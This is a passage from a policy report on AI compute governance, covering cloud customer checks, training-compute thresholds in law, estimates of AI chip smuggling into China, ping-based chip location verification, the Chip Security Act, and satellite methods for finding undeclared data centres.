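| Information | Does the company have it? | What it can reveal | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Who is renting | Yes, with false details |
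| Chips rented and hours used | Yes | The most computation the customer could have done | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between servers | Yes | Whether the work resembles training | Yes, but probably at a cost in efficiency |
| How busy each chip is | In some companies | A closer estimate of the computation | Yes, but probably at a cost in efficiency |
| Code, data and model settings | No | What the model is and what it learns from | The company does not normally look |

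Heim and colleagues would often leave these records with the company until officials legally demanded them. Governments could also receive anonymous statistics on compute use and might require immediate reports of very large training runs.

A verifier also compares a customer's account of its work with the behaviour of the machines. If a customer claimed to be training several small models but was actually training one large one, the job would probably keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular traffic between servers and little traffic to the internet. Software can learn to recognise such patterns. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues cite, software identified with 95 per cent accuracy which of ten types of AI model a job involved, using a collection of more than 3,000 jobs.

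That result may not hold in commercial data centres. Researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a small range of hardware, and jobs run by a customer with something to hide would be harder to classify. An error rate of 5 per cent would mean ten mistakes in every 200 jobs, and some of those mistakes could put an innocent company under investigation. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest asking customers to declare what they are doing and following up the doubtful cases.

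A cloud company cannot tell what data a customer is training a model on, or whether the customer has run a safety test, without reading the customer's code or data. Special hardware might let customers prove such things without revealing the rest of their code or data, but in 2024 this was still mostly at the research stage.

Enforcement is technically the easiest role, since cloud companies already close accounts for unpaid bills and abuse. Blocking one particular model while leaving the rest of the account running is much harder, because the company does not know which model is which. Heim and colleagues also found no explicit power in US law in 2024 to make a cloud company stop a foreign customer from training a model that someone might misuse later.

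### From chip-hours to training compute

A cloud company can estimate the size of a training run from its bills:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the job achieves. An H100 has a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A customer who runs 10,000 of them at 40 per cent utilisation for 30 days (2.59 million seconds) therefore does

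10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.59 million ≈ 10²⁵ operations.

The bill gives the number of chips and the hours, and the chip's data sheet gives the peak speed, but utilisation is uncertain. Without any information about utilisation, the company can say only that the customer did at most 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, or about twice that if the job used 8-bit numbers. Measurements from the chips would narrow the range.

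Even an exact total of the computing a customer used would not show that the customer had trained one large model, because the same chips could have trained five smaller ones or answered users' questions. The total is most useful for ruling out customers whose chips could not have reached a legal threshold, and nearly all customers are in that group.

Heim and colleagues use the same method to estimate that a run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation. But those figures give about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, so roughly 38,000 chips would be enough. A regulator that used the larger number to decide which customers to check would miss some of the runs it was looking for.

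### The thresholds in law

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The customer with 10,000 H100s would reach this threshold in about 29 days.

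California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, counting both original training and later fine-tuning. The same customer would need more than nine months to reach it. Developers above the threshold must publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, uses the same figure of 10²⁶.

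All three laws place these duties on the developer. None requires a cloud company to count a customer's chip-hours or tell a regulator when the total passes the threshold. If a developer did not report a large run, regulators might not learn of it until the developer released the model, even though the cloud company had the evidence in its billing system.

### Attempts to make cloud companies check

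The most detailed attempt to change this was *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, a rule that the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in January 2024. It drew on a 2021 presidential order about cyber-attacks and President Biden's 2023 order on AI.

American cloud companies would have had to collect every customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. They would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and any foreign individual who controlled a customer or owned at least a quarter of it. They would have had to keep the records for two years after the account closed or was last used. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to make the same checks, and an American company would have had 30 days to drop a reseller that did not.

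The companies would also have reported any foreign customer training a large AI model that could help with cyber-attacks. They would have given the customer's details and disclosed that the training run existed, but the proposal did not ask for safety test results or a description of the model. It left the technical definition of a "large" model for later.

The identity checks applied to almost any rented server, including free trials, whether or not the customer used it for AI. Cloud companies would have had to check even someone abroad who wanted a small machine for a website. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, told the department that it had "grave concerns" about the effects on companies and on users who value their privacy. Heim and colleagues limit their scheme to customers with enough compute for frontier AI, which would avoid much of this objection.

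The proposal was narrow in other respects. It did not require verification of American customers, and it did not count foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies as American providers. If a Malaysian subsidiary ran the hypothetical data centre in Johor, the rule might have applied to it only as a reseller.

The department did not know how many firms the rule would affect. Its estimates ran from 25, if only the main cloud companies counted, to 1,837, if every American telecoms reseller also sold cloud services. It estimated that the identity checks alone would cost the whole industry between $78,000 and $72 million a year. These figures assume that each firm would open between 100 and 1,000 relevant accounts a year, which seems very low for a company like Amazon. According to Egan and Heim, American financial firms spent an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022 complying with rules against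 financial crime, though these firms have many more customers to check.

AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* summarises a March 2025 copy of the proposal, which had not become law by then. President Trump had revoked Biden's AI order that January, removing the basis for the reports on training runs. The identity checks are more likely to be revived. They rest on a national emergency that the president has extended to April 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026).

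California nearly imposed a broader duty. Senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify all customers, including American ones, who rented enough compute to train a frontier model, and to be able to shut down their work. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. The 2025 law that followed has no such duty.

Since then, the US government has mostly added customer checks to its export controls. In the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, it warned cloud companies that they might become accomplices to an illegal export if they helped certain foreign customers train models whose weights were export-controlled, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*. The warning no longer served a purpose once the government removed the control on weights.

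The January 2026 rule on selling H200s to China includes a know-your-customer duty. The buyer must use "rigorous" procedures to keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Exporters must also list the intended remote users with ties to China, Russia and several other countries, according to PolicyRisk. The November 2026 rule on remote access also requires data centres to find out who owns their customers. Congress may add to these powers through the Remote Access Security Act, which passed the House by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.

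Neither these export rules nor Norway's customer checks cover whether a customer is training a model above a safety threshold, so the full scheme that Heim and colleagues describe remains a proposal.

### Ways around the checks

An AI developer could divide a training run among several cloud companies so that each saw only part of it. Bank customers split their cash transactions in a similar way when American banks began reporting those above $10,000, until Congress made the practice a crime. The developer could also use the companies one after another, renting 10,000 H100s from one for 15 days and then moving the half-trained model to a second for another 15. Neither company would see more than about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the EU threshold.

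Heim and colleagues suggest that companies could record how fast a customer was computing as well as the total amount of computing. In this example, both companies would notice a customer working at the speed of a very large training run. They also suggest that companies could compare records, although American competition law may restrict this. Egan and Heim want the government to publish guidance on what the law allows.

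Heim and colleagues also argue that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is just above today's models, a developer would have to split a next-generation training run among more than ten suppliers to stay below it, and few companies have clusters that large. This argument holds only for models far above the threshold. A developer could keep a run of 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations below a limit of 10²⁵ by splitting it between two suppliers.

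Developers that own their data centres are a bigger problem because they, like Google, would have to report on themselves. Even a developer that rents may have close financial ties to its supplier, as Anthropic does with Amazon, and both profit when the model succeeds. Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to internal use, and suggest direct inspections, protection for whistleblowers and licences for the cloud companies themselves. These measures seem necessary, but they give up much of the original advantage, since the government would again be doing the checking.

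Companies left to enforce rules on their own may not do so, as happened in American banking. Regulators did not enforce reporting under the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000.

Shell companies can hide the real customer. The 2024 proposal tried to prevent this by having cloud companies identify anyone who owned at least 25 per cent of a customer, but five partners with 20 per cent each would go unidentified unless the cloud company discovered that one of them was in charge. Egan and Heim would also have cloud companies ask for lists of directors and check them against government registers. For the riskiest customers, Heim and colleagues suggest commissioning intelligence reports, as banks sometimes do. Cloud companies could not check every customer this thoroughly, but they could reasonably do so for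 the few who can pay for tens of thousands of chips.

### Privacy and the risk of losing customers

Heim and colleagues think privacy law should cause fewer difficulties for their scheme than for general identity checks, because it mainly protects individuals, while frontier developers are companies. Commercial secrecy remains a serious concern, because a competitor or a foreign intelligence service could use a record of chip-hours to tell when a developer was about to finish a new model.

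Foreign customers have some reason to be suspicious of US access to their data. In 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to order access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts, and European courts have twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the US. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could report customers in allied countries to those countries' own governments, which would then share some information with the US government. They also suggest letting companies report only suspected violations rather than everything they record.

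Customers who dislike these arrangements might move to a cloud company in a country with fewer rules. Companies warned of this when the Commerce Department first asked for comments in 2021. To prevent it, Heim and colleagues say that governments should agree on common standards, and that the United States and its allies could refuse advanced chips to countries that do not adopt them. For now, these customers have few alternatives, because American companies own most AI compute, and data centres elsewhere still mostly need American-designed chips.

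The November export rule gives some idea of what customers do when access becomes harder. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers delayed or cancelled after the rule. The firm expects Chinese developers to move training to China while running finished models abroad. But the export rule can deny Chinese companies the chips altogether. A KYC scheme would let most customers continue once they had shown who they were, so it should drive away far fewer.

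## Can a chip's location be checked after it is sold?

Customer checks cover only chips whose operator answers to a regulator. If smugglers take a server from a warehouse in Malaysia to a data centre in Shenzhen, no cloud company's billing records will show it. The officials who enforce American export rules have few ways to find out where a chip is after its maker ships it.

The leading proposal is to measure how long a chip takes to respond to a signal from a computer at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick response proves the chip is near that computer. Nvidia already uses a form of this method, and Congress is close to requiring some kind of location check for exported AI chips.

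### How many chips have smugglers taken to China?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI compute. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Epoch AI estimated the total from both ends of the trade. At the export end, it added up the cases that prosecutors and journalists have made public, which come to nearly 300,000 H100e. Two cases account for most of these. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, about 141,000 H100e, although the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of servers to China. In the other case, Megaspeed, the Singapore importer, bought at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but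 Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 across Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 would amount to some 111,000 H100e.

Epoch AI then lowered the total to account for allegations that may be false and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The upward adjustment is far larger. It assumes that investigators have detected between 10 and 80 per cent of the trade, with a median of 25 per cent, a guess that draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The two adjustments give a median estimate of about 530,000 H100e.

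Epoch AI estimated sales within China, where reselling the chips is legal, by multiplying the number of vendors by the number of chips each might sell. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. With an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, this method gives a median of about 700,000 H100e. The published figure blends the two results.

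Other estimates fall within the same range. CNAS put the number at 140,000 chips for 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated the equivalent of 452,000 H100s for 2024 and 2025 combined. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI also took its 2024 vendor numbers from CNAS.

Customs records provide more independent evidence. Chinese and Malaysian records of their server trade differ by more than $3 billion, which Juniewicz considers consistent with smuggling. At the prices in the Supermicro case, that sum would buy roughly 180,000 H100e. But the two countries may also classify some shipments differently, and not every server contains AI chips.

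C4ADS found 50 individual shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about half a year, often as part of much larger contracts. These totals are small because C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, so they are better evidence of the routes than of the volume.

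Nvidia used to play down chip smuggling. In August 2025 Marketplace (2025), an American business-news programme, reported the company's view that building large data centres from smuggled chips made no technical or economic sense. In December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

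### Timing a reply

Ping-based location verification relies on a secret key inside the chip. The chip can sign messages with this key, but the chip's owner should not be able to read or copy the key. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and sends back. The server checks the signature to confirm that this particular chip replied, and measures how long the exchange took.

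Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways:

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore means the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a round trip between them takes at least 26 milliseconds. If the H100s in the hypothetical Johor data centre respond to a server in Singapore within 3 milliseconds, they are within 300 km of it and cannot be in China.

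Real replies are slower than the formula implies, because cables take detours and the chip needs time to sign the message. The owner can also add delay on purpose. But nobody can remove the travel time, so the result is an upper bound on the distance. The owner of a chip in Shenzhen therefore cannot make it appear to be in Malaysia. Delaying replies can make a chip in Malaysia appear further away, but this gains the owner nothing. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that an unusually slow reply is itself a warning sign.

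A microwave link can carry a signal faster than fibre, so a strict bound should use the speed of light in air, about 300 km per millisecond. The radius for a 10-millisecond round trip then grows to 1,500 km. A circle of that radius around Singapore still does not reach mainland China.

The random number and the signature are essential, because a chip cannot sign the number before receiving it and another machine cannot sign it without the chip's key. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019) reports that ordinary internet pings do not protect the timing against tampering, and that someone who combines ways of lengthening and shortening the apparent delay can fake a location to within a few tens of kilometres.

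Timing checks are less useful near the border of a prohibited country. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, so a server there would have to receive a chip's reply in under 1.4 milliseconds to rule out that the chip was across the border. Using several servers in different directions can narrow the area, because each reply time limits how far the chip can be from that server, but every server would have to be nearby and have a fast connection. This limitation matters in practice because Vietnam is on one of the routes C4ADS found.

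*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, found the method much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough for enforcing export controls. It estimated that a version needing only new software would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It recommended combining the checks with a central register of where each chip is supposed to be.

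### What timing cannot reveal

In the hypothetical Johor case, the chips would pass every location check because they never leave Malaysia, even while their Chinese customer trained a model on them from China. Tech Policy Press makes a similar objection, that a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Pings can help only with smuggling, but Senator Tim Scott, who chaired the hearing, complained about both smuggling and remote access (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

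Delay-based checks also need a chip that is switched on and connected. Avellar notes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that they give little visibility while chips are in transit or storage. American authorities have used a cruder method for chips in transit, hiding tracking devices in some shipments they considered likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

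A chip that stops responding to location checks may be in China, but it may also be broken, in storage or on a network that its owner keeps off the internet for security. If 1 per cent of a million chips were offline for innocent reasons on the day of a check, investigators would have 10,000 unresponsive chips to explain. They would probably have to look for patterns, such as a whole shipment that never connected or several racks that stopped responding in the same week.

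The most serious technical weakness is that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract the key it uses to sign replies, as Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. A smuggler could then send the chip to Shenzhen and leave an ordinary computer in Malaysia to sign replies, and the reply times would still indicate that the chip was in Malaysia. Tee and Happel propose recognising each GPU by small peculiarities of its hardware instead. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small tests.

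### CSET's comparison of methods

In October 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Tracking AI Chips*, which compares ways to check where exported chips are. Feldgoise explained the findings in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with Tavenner (2026).

One paper considered five categories of methods for checking a chip's location: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, pings, and "topology" methods that infer a chip's location from the networks it connects to. An acceptable method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. Every other method fell short on security, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

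One of Epoch AI's cases suggests why location checks need to be repeatable: an inspector who sees chips on delivery cannot know where they will be six months later. A broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company. The order was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff to check the installation, but Epoch AI still counts the 2,400 chips among those diverted.

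The CSET researchers compared inspections and pings by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and calculating each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would probably find. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. The result therefore holds across many assumptions, including different amounts of smuggling, but only within the ranges the researchers chose. They had no record of a working ping system facing real smugglers to base those ranges on.

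Feldgoise says pings have "serious limitations" and that nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter. He expects them to give investigators leads and to make smugglers spend money on evasion. He thinks complete prevention is impossible even with better tools, and that the aim should be to find and break up the large smuggling rings.

CSET recommends adding a small number of physical inspections to a ping system. Inspectors can follow up suspicious replies and examine chips that have stopped responding. But a host government that wants to protect its data-centre industry could slow the most useful part of an investigation by withholding consent. The researchers would initially let companies choose any method that met the four criteria.

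### What Nvidia has already deployed

There is little public evidence from real-world use. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) describes a working system that adds digital signatures to ordinary timing tools and tolerates some dishonest participants, but the system locates internet addresses, not AI chips.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software comes closest to a large trial of location checks on chips. Nvidia presented it in December 2025 as an optional service for monitoring power use, overheating and faults. The customer installs a small program that sends data from each server to Nvidia. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are at their authorised sites, and that it now covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Megaspeed alone imported more GPUs than the service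 covers.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Those that do not join will reportedly be unable to qualify as official Nvidia partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). This gives legitimate companies a strong reason to comply, but it may not matter to a front company that plans to resell its chips within weeks.

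Another gap is that the customer installs the software, so a smuggler can leave it out. The software can cryptographically confirm a chip's integrity, a process called attestation, but only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence*. The H100 and H200 belong to the older Hopper generation, so the software can monitor the chips in the hypothetical Johor data centre but cannot confirm their integrity in this way. Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia also cannot use it to switch off a chip that turns up in China.

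Huang (2026) told senators in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling, but that no company could stop it alone. In his written statement, he gave no figures for chips found in the wrong place. The use of Fleet Intelligence on 100,000 GPUs is good evidence that monitoring at this scale is practical, but little evidence of how well it works against an owner who is trying to cheat.

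### The Chip Security Act

The US government first tried to encourage location checks through the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Companies seeking national validation under the rule had to be able to verify that their chips had not left the country concerned. The rule named delay-based checks as one option, according to rebuilding.tech. The government never enforced the rule, so there is no evidence of how this condition would have worked in practice.

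Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill covered the export categories for high-performance AI chips and would have required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Under the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, the Commerce Secretary would have up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that a company exports, reexports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks for illegal diversion, as far as practicable, using techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect. The requirement would apparently not apply to chips already installed abroad until their owners moved or sold them.

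Under the Act, the Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, which could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits at the buyer's site. If the department chose audits alone, exporters could comply without using pings.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects to the word "periodic" because an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move equipment in or out beforehand. Rehman argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice and, while claiming no legal expertise, also considers the deadlines far too long. The criticism of predictable visits seems right whatever the legal drafting allows, and the department could address it by ordering unannounced audits. A one-year deadline is harder to defend for software that Nvidia already runs, though it would give other chip companies time to build their own.

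The Chip Security Act is now part of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for a group of chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The text that negotiators released five days later includes the Act and two other measures on chip exports to China, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The House Rules Committee was due to consider the defence bill on 9 December, before final votes in both chambers.

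### The dispute over the Act

Opponents have argued that the technology is not ready. Tech Policy Press calls real-time tracking infeasible at scale, because chips sit inside servers in complicated and often opaque installations, and interpreting their locations would take vast infrastructure and international cooperation. The Act's requirement is easier to meet, because an occasional reply from a chip can rule out China without identifying the rack or even the city it is in.

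Nvidia seems to have been less doubtful in private. Newsroom America, citing *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the company told Bill Foster, a congressman who backs the Act, that the tracking requirements were technically feasible, even as the industry opposed the legislation. Nvidia's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers also suggests that tracking is feasible. The doubts about smugglers who extract keys or keep chips offline are better founded, and only adversarial tests could settle them.

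The dispute over backdoors is about what else a location check might let someone do. Nvidia has said that its chips should have "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch would let someone disable the chip remotely. A foreign attacker who discovered either one could use it against every customer at once.

*The Chip Security Act*, a paper by CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that the bill "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms. The clause it quotes only prevents anyone from reading the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or a geofence, which would stop a chip working outside a permitted area. The clause does not stop a company from building such a mechanism or another law from requiring one.

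The supporters are right, however, that a signed reply to a ping gives the sender no control over the chip. It reveals roughly where the chip is, and under the Act companies would hold that information, not the government. Some risk remains because any new software that answers outside messages may contain mistakes. A customer could limit this risk by routing the pings through one closely guarded machine on its network, though the slightly longer delay would slightly widen the circle in which the chip could be. Nvidia's choice to publish the code of its monitoring program also helps, because customers can check what it sends.

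American companies could lose sales if buyers distrust the mechanism, even if it is harmless. John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law, told Marketplace that compulsory tracking could backfire if the aim is to preserve American supremacy in AI. CSIS asks whether built-in controls would preserve global trust in American technology. A foreign government might accept that today's software only measures delay but still worry about what a later update could do.

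CAIS Action Fund argues that location checks would increase chip sales. Without them, the Commerce Department has to choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers towards Chinese chips, and generous exports, which supply smugglers. If officials could verify that chips stayed where they were approved to be, they could approve more exports. This is plausible, but the Act does not require the department to approve any, so exporters would bear the cost of the checks with no guarantee of more sales.

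Neither side has much evidence about how buyers would react. Few of them could switch suppliers soon, because Huawei's output is still small. Nvidia would lose some orders from front companies, which is the purpose of the Act. It would be more likely to lose honest customers if Chinese manufacturers could offer comparable chips in quantity without a location check.

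## Can an undeclared data centre be found?

If a chip stops responding to location checks, or its owner never registered it, investigators have to look for the building instead. Outsiders have found and measured very large AI data centres whose owners were not hiding them. There is much less evidence about small sites, or sites whose owners try to hide them.

### The signs of a large site

Construction is the easiest stage to spot because it changes so much land. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, at 10 metres per pixel, are sharp enough to show land clearing and the outline of a new site. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study from the Federation of American Scientists, used these and sharper images to follow a 100-megawatt project at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025 the builder announced that the steel structures were complete,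 but an image from eighteen days earlier shows unfinished foundations. The steel seems to have been nearing completion only in August.

Satellite images need pixels of about 50 centimetres or less to show what a building is for. At that resolution, an analyst can tell a data centre's cooling units and generators from a warehouse's loading bays. FAS limited its study to sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings without these visible features. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) set a lower limit. They consider satellites reliable above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, and think they might fail below that. The 10-megawatt figure comes from an earlier analysis, not a trial, and may be optimistic. Sites of that size still matter because 10,000 H100s could pass the EU's training threshold in about a month.

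Heat could show whether a finished building is in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because their chips run constantly. FAS leaves thermal imaging to future research, but it expects useful detail from HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 that can take thermal images with 3.5-metre pixels. The size of the smallest data centre the satellite could detect is unknown.

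Governments could also look for unexplained electricity use in grid records, which they might have to steal, or with their own measuring devices. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) warns that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations. A site with its own power station would not appear in grid records, but its turbines may be visible. In April 2025 an aerial photograph showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, where permits allowed 15.

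Paperwork can help identify a data centre of almost any size if the authorities publish it. American air-quality permits, for instance, list a site's diesel generators and their capacity. Customs records of specialised parts are more useful for big projects, because small orders don't stand out. Big projects also employ many construction workers. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) cites a local report of nearly 30,000 workers on 22 data-centre projects in one industrial zone, an average of about 1,400 per project.

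### How much have outsiders found?

Epoch AI's open database is the best public test of whether undeclared data centres can be found. It began in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15 per cent of the AI compute delivered worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimate for 3 December is 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent.

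The missing half is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI leaves out most data centres that opened before 2024 and generally researches the biggest first. It also acknowledges that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute.

Most of its discoveries start with a news report, a company announcement or someone else's database. In one case the researchers knew only that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They scanned images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings as similar to those at an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta data centre in Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites.

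A search without such a hint would be much harder. FAS doubts it is feasible because even very large data centres can look too generic to recognise, and describes automated detection as mostly conceptual. Recent high-resolution images cost at least $15 per square kilometre, so one complete set covering China would cost more than $140 million. A government could afford that, or use its own satellites, but someone would still have to examine the images.

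### From cooling equipment to computing power

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the capacity of the cooling equipment indicates how much power the computers can draw. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, its floor area and the number and size of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products. It then calculates

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

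chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server and network overhead).

"IT power" is the power available to the computing equipment. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from lights and power supplies, and the second overhead accounts for everything in the racks besides the AI chips. If Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site uses, it infers them from what the owner was buying at the time. It then uses the chips' peak speed to calculate the site's H100 equivalents.

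At a Google data centre in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated their cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. The cooling-water flow listed in a permit implies a capacity of about 212 megawatts. Where Epoch AI could compare the model's predictions with another figure, they were between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure.

Those comparisons somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI adjusted it using the same reference figures, some of which were themselves estimates. A further analysis suggests that 80 per cent of the model's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying equipment can cause a far larger error. Epoch AI at first mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

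### Why so few Chinese sites?

Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualisation of Epoch AI's data, shows only three of the 86 sites in China and attributes the low number to the limits of open sources. Epoch AI's directory includes Huawei's sites at Horinger and Wuhu and the operator VNET's site at Bayin Ulanqab. If these are the three, they hold perhaps 250,000 to 300,000 H100e, roughly a quarter of what Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, or a smaller share if the total includes smuggled chips.

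This is partly because the project started with American sites and relies on permits, which many countries do not put online. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) adds that the largest tenant of China's data centres does not file an American-style annual report, several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange, and most of the primary sources are in Chinese. Published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15.

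Everlyn and colleagues have mapped more than 1,000 Chinese facilities with a combined capacity of over 24 gigawatts. Their count covers data centres of all kinds, so it does not show where the AI chips are. But it suggests that many gaps in Western databases come from a lack of Chinese-language research rather than concealment.

### Measuring Huawei's site at Horinger

Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) excluded the North zone because it probably had too few cooling towers for dense racks of AI servers. That left four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling.

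They looked for water vapour above the cooling towers and coloured "ghosts" around the fans to find out which buildings were running. The ghosts appear when a fan is turning, because the satellite records different colours at slightly different moments. Three buildings showed signs of activity. The fourth seemed finished but idle.

The estimate of 81,000 H100e follows from the steps below. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives 170 megawatts and the occupancy rate. Dividing the megawatts by the rate gives the figure for three full buildings.

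| Step | Result | Where error enters |
|---|---|---|
| Convert the cooling units on four buildings into IT power | 286 MW | The same unit can run at different capacities |
| Leave out the idle building | about 224 MW | Moving fans do not show how many servers are on |
| Allow for empty racks, at 76% occupancy | 170 MW | The rate is for the whole Horinger district |
| Divide by about 1.5 kW per chip, including overheads | 113,000 chips | Epoch AI infers the chip types from Huawei's sales |
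| Convert to H100 equivalents | 81,000 H100e | Huawei's stated speeds may differ from real performance |

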